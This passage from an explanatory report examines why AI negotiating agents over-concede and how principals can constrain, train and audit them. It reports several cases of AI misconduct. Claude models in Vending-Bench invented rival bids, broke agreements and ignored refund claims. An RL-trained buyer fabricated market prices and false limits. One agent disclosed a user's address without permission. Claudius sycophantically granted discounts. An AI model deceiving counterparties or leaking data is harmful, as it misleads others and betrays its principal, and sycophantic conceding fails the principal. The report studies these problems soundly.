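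At least one apparent concession was confusion, in which an agent made a counter-offer and added the word that signals acceptance to the same message. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that they did not test the sycophancy explanation and that separating it from faulty reasoning would take another study.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt on Slack with real customers who were trying to pay less.

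Customers talked Claudius into many discount codes and used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that the point was excellent. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing" to grant such requests.

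Some of Claudius's other mistakes don't fit that explanation. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. An agent eager to please would have said yes and made $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the drink for free. It sold metal cubes at a loss partly because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

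Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After these changes, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

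After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund gives up the whole sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, which may be why Cash was such a weak check on Claudius.

Anthropic had not trained any of these models to run a shop, so the fall in discounts shows that better instructions, tools and supervision can suppress the behaviour while the assistant training stays in place. That training may still be the original cause, and the rise in refunds suggests that some general leniency remained. The fall in discounts can't be attributed to any single change, because the model, tools and prompts all changed during the project and the staff grew tired of asking for deals. Anthropic still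 suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

### Playing a selfish character

Claudius had no tough persona, so its discounts are not evidence for or against the third premise. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can portray unpleasant people. They had leading models continue scenes as 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a profile of the character and the scene. Another language model then looked for lines or actions that didn't fit the character's traits.

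Models averaged 3.21 when playing moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, whose self-interest makes them the closest match to a hard bargainer. All 11 models for which Yi and colleagues list this drop scored 0.24 to 0.65 points lower. Models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A negotiator that did the same would sound aggressive but still concede, like the buyer who calls the lamp junk and then pays $80 for it.

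The drop is consistent but small. A score starts at 5 and loses at least half a point for even a minor inconsistency, so the 0.43-point gap between flawed heroes and egoists is less than one extra minor inconsistency per character. The study did not include base models, so it can't show that assistant training caused the drop. It also measured how convincing a performance was, whereas a negotiator has to make decisions about money.

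In bargaining, giving a model a persona has often overcome any habit of agreeing. Every model in Jeon and colleagues' games was an assistant, yet the competitive persona raised a seller's share by 42 points. In the haggling experiments, assistants given a disagreeable persona refused nearly every deal.

Recent Claude models also bargain ruthlessly when they have a clear goal. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. The model invented rival bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have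 led to refunds. Claudius, an earlier Claude model with a similar job, had given refunds and discounts to almost anyone who asked.

The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, though a weaker version may be true. The habit may override an instruction that is mild or only describes a bargaining style, but give way when the agent has a goal it can measure.

### What would happen without the training

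The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. The comparisons of base models with their trained versions measured prediction and cooperation, not prices, and the base models were often more cooperative.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.7 but was much worse at negotiation. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. We would expect this result if the training that made Opus 4.8 better behaved had also made it more agreeable, though the comparison doesn't test that directly.

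But Opus 4.8 was not agreeable in general. In the competitive version of the test, it charged far more than its rivals for a Coke and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. It also did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning from the maximum setting to high. At the maximum, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory and made it compress its records more than twice as often. Forgetting earlier quotes as a result could have made it a worse negotiator.

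The Qwen assistant that Liu and colleagues trained on prices progressed through four phases, from naive bargaining to skilled persuasion. Assistant training therefore does not prevent a model from learning to bargain hard. The price training may have taught the model strategy, made it less agreeable, or both.

A more direct experiment would reduce a negotiator's sycophancy without changing anything else about it. The software in *The Silicon Mirror* estimates how much pressure a user is applying and responds with progressively stronger corrections. It cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 46.0% to 14.2% for the Gemini model and from 9.6% to 1.4% for the Claude model. If sycophancy causes over-concession, negotiators using similar software should win a larger share of the surplus.

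### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent may also concede because it doesn't know how to bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the sale of a car. Two copies of a large Qwen model negotiated ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, interior and warranty. Each agent had its own random priorities and received a score from 0 (the worst contract possible for it) to 1 (its ideal contract). In some talks, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

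That list should help whoever has it. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can demand a higher price for it. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

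When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller slightly worse. Chance could explain the seller's loss but probably not the buyer's gain. However, the gain may be partly due to leaving out impasses. If the results cover only completed deals, as they do in a second experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, counting impasses as zero puts the buyer back at about 0.56, where it started, and lowers the seller's result from 0.39 to 0.31. Either way, the seller did not benefit from having the list. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained 0.07 when only the seller had the list.

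The agents had understood the information. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's priorities in their reasoning was correct. This partly measures reading, since their prompt listed those priorities, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things about each new offer:

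c = Σ max(0, d·Δ)

g = (1 ÷ K) Σ sign(θ)·Δ

Here Δ is the change in a term as a fraction of its range. In the first formula, d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks the counterpart prefers, so c measures how far the offer moves in that direction. In the second, θ is the weight the agent puts on a term, and g is the average movement in the agent's favour across its K highest priorities.

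Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it cuts the price by 0.2 of the range and asks for nothing back, c is 0.2 and g is (−0.2 + 0) ÷ 2, or −0.1. If it also cuts the trade-in allowance by 0.3, g rises to +0.05 and the concession has been paid for. In the experiment, g was usually close to zero or negative when an agent made a concession. (The measure is rather strict, because it misses any repayment that comes in a later offer.)

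Final deals had the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000 on average. In 123 sedan sales, the final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

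In the second experiment, agents had to write down before each offer what they would give and what they would ask for in return. This did not make deals more efficient, and the rate of failed talks between informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. Each agent's plan was sensible on its own, but the two sides' plans clashed. In one exchange, the buyer offered a change to the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering free accessories in return for moving the allowance back to $5,000.

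Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models can work out what a counterpart wants but can't turn that knowledge into a strategy over several rounds. Their results are poor evidence for choosing between weak strategy and sycophancy, though, because an agreeable assistant acting as the seller would also learn what the buyer wants and then concede it without getting anything in return.

The difference between roles is more informative. Qwen sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. Both had the same assistant training, so a general habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation. A habit of serving customers would fit better, and a model could learn it from assistant training or from examples of shop assistants in its training text. DeepSeek-R1 buyers, however, were accommodating too.

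The prompt also encouraged concessions. It contained the line "Making a deal is important!" and instructions to consider any reasonable offer seriously and to converge in later rounds. None of the agents had a tough persona.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides sycophancy and weak strategy, agents may concede because they learned cooperative habits from human text before any assistant training, because their instructions were too vague to act on, or because conceding was a reasonable way to avoid an impasse. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results.

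| Explanation | What it predicts | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training | A version of the model without it concedes less, and less sycophantic models win more | Not with prices and a tough persona |
| Weak strategy | Agents waste useful information about the counterpart | Yes, but sycophancy predicts this too |
| Habits from human text | A base model concedes as much as its assistant version | Only in games of cooperation |
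| Vague instructions | Specific instructions win a larger share | Yes, with mixed results |
| Fear of impasse | Agents hold out more when failure would cost them less | Yes, in small OpenAI models, which did not |

Specific instructions have helped in some cases. An automated search for better bargaining instructions raised GPT-5's score in TERMS-Bench, and checking costs before quoting a price helped Claudius. But the informed agents in the car sale had detailed advice, including never to give away "for free" anything the other side valued, and they still did. To work, an instruction may have to specify something the agent can check, such as whether a price is above cost, rather than a principle to apply over many rounds.

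Fear of an impasse would often be reasonable, but a negotiator weighing that risk would hold out longer when it had a better alternative. In Shah and colleagues' house-sale negotiations, the agents' prices barely changed with their leverage, or moved in the wrong direction. This suggests that those models were not weighing the risk of an impasse, although stronger models might.

Project Deal supports an explanation based on ability. Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic assistants, but Opus got better prices. Anthropic found that items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The items differed, so part of that gap may not come from bargaining. The two models may also differ in how agreeable they are.

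In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5 took almost the whole surplus once it knew the counterpart's limit. This is the best evidence against a large role for sycophancy, because a model too agreeable to press its advantage would not have done so. Knowing the limit helped much more than the list of priorities did in the car sale, probably because a model can turn a limit directly into an offer but has to work out a series of trades from a list of priorities.

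Social pressure had a smaller effect in the same benchmark. The tone of the counterpart's messages lowered agents' scores by about 7 points at most, compared with the 33 points GPT-5 gained from knowing the limit. These figures don't establish the maximum effect of sycophancy, because an agent might also give way to a refusal with no message. The benchmark's counterpart was also a program, whereas Claudius gave most of its discounts to people who kept asking.

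## Handing a negotiation to an agent: limits, checks and training

Someone who hires a broker to sell a house can expect care, loyalty and confidentiality. The broker should find out what similar houses sold for before naming a price, put the owner's interests ahead of the buyer's, and keep the owner's minimum secret. Hua and colleagues expect much the same of an AI agent, which should protect private information, work out what the counterpart wants, judge when to concede, and seek a deal that serves its principal. An agent that concedes too much may not have known how to get a better price, may have been too eager to please the other side, or may have given away its limit.

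### Agents that already haggle

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within a month and a half. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, used his. Muse found that a shop had cut the price of shirts he had just bought. When the shop refused to match the lower price, Muse suggested wording to request a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. Muse also phoned companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year.

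Muse can make phone calls for paying subscribers, but only to US businesses, and many of them hang up on it, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. It sometimes suggests a sensible tactic without being asked. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's Muse offered to call an internet provider and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving.

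In 2022, before these products existed, a bot from the company DoNotPay got $10 a month off an engineer's Comcast bill. Gizmodo's *This Oddly Polite Chatbot Will Fight With Comcast Support* reports that the bot's maker found it "a bit too polite" and admitted that it had exaggerated the internet outages it complained about.

A saving doesn't show that an agent bargained well. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer who had ChatGPT renegotiate his Verizon internet bill after Comcast offered him a faster connection for $50 a month. After just over an hour of live chat, ChatGPT had cut the bill from $94.99 to $69.99 a month and obtained a $47.50 credit, saving him $347.50 over a year. But nobody outside Verizon knows how much more the company would have conceded, and a year with Verizon would still cost $792.38, compared with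 $600 at Comcast's price. Staying was worthwhile only if he would pay $192 to avoid switching, or if Comcast's offer had costs that the report leaves out.

Agents can also disclose private information. One user told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The principal may bear the consequences of such mistakes. Wells Fargo, an American bank, now says in its terms of service that customers who give an AI agent their login details are solely responsible for what it does.

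### What a number can control

Software can enforce a dollar limit but not an instruction to be tough, and a dollar limit also leaves the model less to interpret. Some of the best evidence for this comes from shopping that involves no haggling.

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users. Half the users were wealthy and half were short of money, but the two groups were otherwise matched. In most versions of the test, the agent could look up the user's profile or read their emails. For the flight task, every agent searched the same 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five.

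When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Across all types of request, though, Opus had the largest gap of any model, at $198. A clear goal therefore worked fairly well for Opus, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users. The models seldom mentioned weighing anything against price.

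When users asked for a flight under $200 instead, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford, which is harder to do with a dollar figure. The gap also shrank partly because the cheapest flight cost $91, so an agent that obeyed a $200 cap could not create a gap of more than $109. The cap prevents the worst outcomes, but it doesn't make the agent look for the cheapest flight.

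The researchers also reduced the gap by blocking access to the financial part of the profile. The average flight gap fell from $198 to $4 for Opus and from $177 to $17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking other parts didn't help, and sometimes widened the gap. GPT-5.5's gap for health insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month when employment details were hidden.

Limiting how much email an agent could read was no protection either. Opus's gap was $59 when it could read a user's whole inbox and $248 when it could open only two messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, and when limited to two messages, it opened both of the financial ones in 97% of trials.

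These agents recommended products and never faced a seller, but a principal can also withhold information in a negotiation. Suppose someone would pay up to $100 for a chair. They could give the agent a limit of $80 and tell it to ask before going higher. The agent can't reveal the $100 figure because it was never told. If it treats its limit as a target, as the cologne buyer did, the mistake costs $20 less. But a seller who won't accept less than $90 may not wait while the agent asks.

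### Fixed offers and a formula in the prompt

A principal could go further and take every price decision away from the model. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tested such a buyer, OG-Narrator, in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Its offers rise linearly from 50% to 100% of the budget over the talks, whatever the seller does.

They compared it with a plain prompt, which asked the model to reason before acting, and with their own method, which gives the model a formula for judging a deal:

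score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match.

The price reduction is the drop from the seller's first price to the final price, divided by the gap between the first price and the seller's cost. The product match measures how close the item bought is to the one the buyer wanted. Each part runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect deal scores about 3. The researchers set the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better.

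The buyer can't see the seller's cost and has to estimate it to use the formula. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed a seller's cost of about $400 and calculated that a price of $450 would give it half of the surplus. In another, it guessed $350, so the same price would give it only a third. With the plain prompt, the model considered feigning disinterest and threatening to leave but didn't work out what any price was worth.

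The table averages results across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each buying a single product from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. An impasse scores zero. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final column excludes the 1.10 points that a buyer gets for any purchase of the right product, even at its maximum price.

| Method | Deals closed | Average score | Score per closed deal | Average score from price alone |
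|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.4% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| Formula in the prompt | 96.6% | 1.75 | 1.81 | 0.68 |
| Fixed offers | 36.2% | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.60 |

The formula improved the result with almost no change in the number of deals, so the gain came from better prices. Fixed offers led to an impasse in nearly two thirds of negotiations, often because the seller left early. But prices in the rest were so good that fixed offers beat the plain prompt on price alone, though the deals that closed may have been the easy ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, fixed offers had the highest overall score of the three methods, although Oh and colleagues state that their own method consistently came first.

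A fixed schedule is therefore useful to a principal who can easily buy elsewhere, but a bad choice for one who needs this particular item.

Extra guidance can also make a weak model negotiate worse. Hua and colleagues told a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to infer what its counterpart wanted, choose a move, and predict the response. Its average score over four kinds of negotiation fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model on examples of the same kind of reasoning, written by GPT-5.2, raised the average to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on moves alone.

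### Training a buyer on the price it gets

Training can also reward good deals directly. Hua and colleagues' method, SocialRL, turns the final price into a reward:

buyer's reward = (p_max − price) ÷ (p_max − p_min).

Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. In the marketplace task, p_max and p_min are the two sides' reservation prices, so the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. In a second task, based on Craigslist ads, p_max is the listing price and p_min is the buyer's private target.

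In the sale with a $275 listing price and a $209 target, the range is $66. Paying $275 earns a reward of 0, paying $242 earns 0.5, and paying $209 earns 1. The untrained assistant model opened at $209 and paid $275, so it earned 0. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and accepted $190. That is $85 below the listing price, and 85 ÷ 66 is 1.29, which is capped at 1. Paying $190 instead of $209 therefore saved the principal $19 but earned the model no extra reward.

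Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. The untrained model opened below its target in just 3% of Craigslist negotiations, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve it. Hua and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate examples. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, predicts how much reward a negotiation will bring. Training makes the choices that led to a result slightly more likely if the result beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short.

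The table shows the buyer's average offers at each stage, converted to dollars for the $275 listing.

| Stage | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Opened below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After imitation and PPO | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

The fully trained buyer raised its offer by $98 over three moves, while the untrained buyer raised its own by only $27. Like the o3 sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' tests, the trained buyer had room to make large concessions because it had opened so ambitiously. Its fourth offer was still below the untrained buyer's first.

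Training raised the average Craigslist reward from 0.318 to 0.583, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.540. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.746 without this training and also beat the trained model in the marketplace. A principal who can use a leading model may gain more from doing so than from training a small one.

Imitation training can make a model concede too much more often. In a game about dividing food, water and firewood between two campers, the untrained model over-conceded in 17.3% of games. Imitation raised this to 29.4%, while PPO alone lowered it to 13.6%. Training on one kind of negotiation can also make a model worse at another. Training on the marketplace raised the Craigslist score to 0.502 but lowered the score in job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.371. Training on calendar appointments nearly halved the Craigslist score.

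### Firm, polite and sometimes untruthful

Before training, 62% of the buyer's opening messages in the marketplace revealed its limit or stated its budget. PPO almost eliminated this. The reward had no explicit penalty for disclosure, but a buyer that reveals its limit tends to pay more and so earns less. PPO also cut the average opening offer from 96% of the buyer's limit to 36%. In the Craigslist task, the untrained buyer mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages, and imitation reduced that to 1.0%.

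The trained models became firmer without becoming rude. The table shows the percentage of messages with courteous language and the percentage with firm language, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable".

| Task | Courteous, before | Courteous, after | Firm, before | Firm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 53% | 51% | 3% | 23% |
| Job negotiation | 35% | 40% | 2% | 43% |
| Campsite supplies | 16% | 59% | 1% | 11% |
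| Dividing books, hats and balls | 8% | 36% | 2% | 2% |

Courteous messages and firm ones were counted separately, so they may not be the same messages. But the Craigslist buyer learned to get much better prices while staying about as courteous as before. A principal who wants a better price doesn't need to ask for a harsh tone, and one who dislikes haggling can use a polite agent that bargains hard.

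The Craigslist buyer also learned to make things up. After imitation, 29.6% of its messages referred to market prices, up from 3.7%. The task didn't include prices for similar items, so the buyer had invented at least some of these comparisons. Hua and colleagues treat this as a flaw. The reward depends only on the price, so the buyer gets the same reward whether it lowers the price with a lie or an honest argument.

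A principal may not want to win $20 by having the agent make a false claim in their name, particularly to a supplier who can check it. They could give the agent a list of real comparable prices and forbid it to cite any others. A program could then compare each figure in a message with the list before sending the message, though it would miss vaguer claims such as "everyone sells these for less".

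### Learning from the reward alone

Liu and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, without giving it any examples to imitate. They used the same reward they had used to score buyers facing difficult sellers. An impasse and a deal at the buyer's limit both earn zero, so the reward does not favor a worthless deal over walking away.

The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model plays the same negotiation several times, and GRPO compares each result with the group's average. If four attempts to buy the cologne earn 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.3, so GRPO makes the choices in the last two attempts more likely and those in the first two less likely.

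The buyer practised on 802 products against an unmodified copy of the same Qwen model. Software blocked any move in which the seller went below its own cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from the seller's mistakes. Its bargaining changed in four phases:

1. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open far below its limit.
2. From round 12 to round 20, it opened so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock.
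3. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers a little and began closing deals again.
4. From round 30 to round 60, it lowered its opening offers once more but kept closing about 90% of deals, in longer conversations.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to better persuasion, but they didn't test the words separately from the offers. The buyer may also have learned how long to wait and how much to raise each offer.

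On 128 new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the best model without negotiation training.

The trained buyer had an advantage in that test because the seller was the same model it had practised against. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half, to 0.408, but GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned only 0.182. The trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4, 75% against 91%, but more than made up for them with better prices. Much of what it had learned therefore carried over to an unfamiliar seller.

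### Sellers can train too

Companies have good reason to train their own negotiators. Clubic cites a Business Insider calculation that insurers would lose $2.8 billion a year in premiums if 5% of American car and home insurance customers used agents to get prices 10% lower.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers. Each negotiation covered a contract with seven to ten terms and lasted at most 12 rounds. The seller scored 0 for its worst possible contract, 1 for its best and −0.3 for an impasse. This seller should accept even its worst contract if the alternative is no deal, whereas Liu and colleagues' buyer could walk away from a worthless deal without penalty. A company that uses such a reward should make sure that an impasse really is that much worse than the worst contract, or it may train the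 agent to give in near the deadline.

The researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The table shows the results over 1,152 negotiations per model, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as the buyers.

| Model size (parameters) | Score before training | Gain at the standard rate | Gain at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.423 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
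| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, the smallest model seemed unable to learn. Tripling the rate helped it and more than tripled the next larger model's gain. But the untrained 12-billion-parameter model scored higher than both smaller models did after training. When trained at the tripled rate, it scored 0.601 as the seller, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.504). Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different internal design, so the gains don't establish a general rule about size.

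Like the Craigslist buyer, the two larger sellers learned to open ambitiously. At the tripled rate, the 12-billion model named any terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%. Its average opening package would have been worth 0.741 if the buyer had accepted it, and the final deals were worth 0.128 less. The 4.5-billion model gained the most but opened this way in only 21% of negotiations, so ambitious openings can't fully explain the gains.

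At the standard rate, about 90% of the two larger sellers' gains came from the buyers' losses. At the tripled rate, about half did, and the rest came from contracts that were worth more to the two sides combined. A company that wants its customers to return should prefer gains from these more valuable contracts.

Another version of the smallest model, trained at ten times the standard rate, shows how an average can mislead. It gained 0.050 overall, but it had practised only against GPT models, and it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. It also included part of its machine-readable offer in the text the buyer could see in 92% of its messages.

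### What a principal can check

Participants in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse deals, so a user's satisfaction is a poor test of how well an agent negotiated. Meta says Muse asks users to approve the final purchase, but by then it is too late to undo a careless offer or the disclosure of a limit. To judge the agent, users need the full record of offers and messages.

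A buyer's first offer, as a share of its limit, shows how much room it left to bargain. The untrained cologne buyer opened at 89% of its limit and the trained one at 18%. No single figure is ideal, because a very low opening can lead to deadlock, as it did in the second phase of Liu and colleagues' training. But an agent that regularly opens above 90% of its limit can't gain much, however firmly it argues afterwards.

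**Disclosure.** The principal can search the agent's messages for the limit, the target price, any deadline and personal details such as an address. A program can do this before each message goes out and block the exact figures. It will miss a remark such as "that's right at the top of my budget", so someone should also read a sample. The agent can keep the real limit secret by stating a false one, as the trained cologne buyer did when it claimed it could go no higher than $30, but the principal may not want an agent that lies.

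For every move, including the final acceptance, the concession record should show both sides' positions, how far each has moved, and what prompted the change. When an item was listed at $275, the untrained buyer raised its offer by $66 in total and the seller ended at the full listing price. The trained buyer raised its offer by $40, from $150 to $190, and the seller came down $85. A concession deserves a closer look if the other side had only refused, complained or repeated itself.

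In a real deal, the principal seldom knows the counterpart's reservation price, so it can only estimate the share of the surplus its agent won. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $100 pays $80. If the seller's minimum could be anywhere from $50 to $80, the buyer's share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Quotes from other sellers can narrow the range, but the principal can rarely tell from a single purchase whether the agent conceded too much.

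A firm that plans to use an agent regularly can measure the share in advance by running the agent against simulated sellers whose minimums the firm has set. Some minimums should be above the buyer's limit, to test whether the agent walks away. The sellers should run on models from more than one company, and an impasse should count as zero whenever a deal was possible. The firm can also test a simple rule, such as conceding 30% of the remaining distance to the limit each time, since an agent that can't beat the rule isn't adding much.

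Such a test can require hundreds of negotiations. Suppose shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a firm tries two prompts in 50 negotiations each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² ÷ 50 + 0.3² ÷ 50), or 6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points. With 200 negotiations per prompt, the standard error falls to 3 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.
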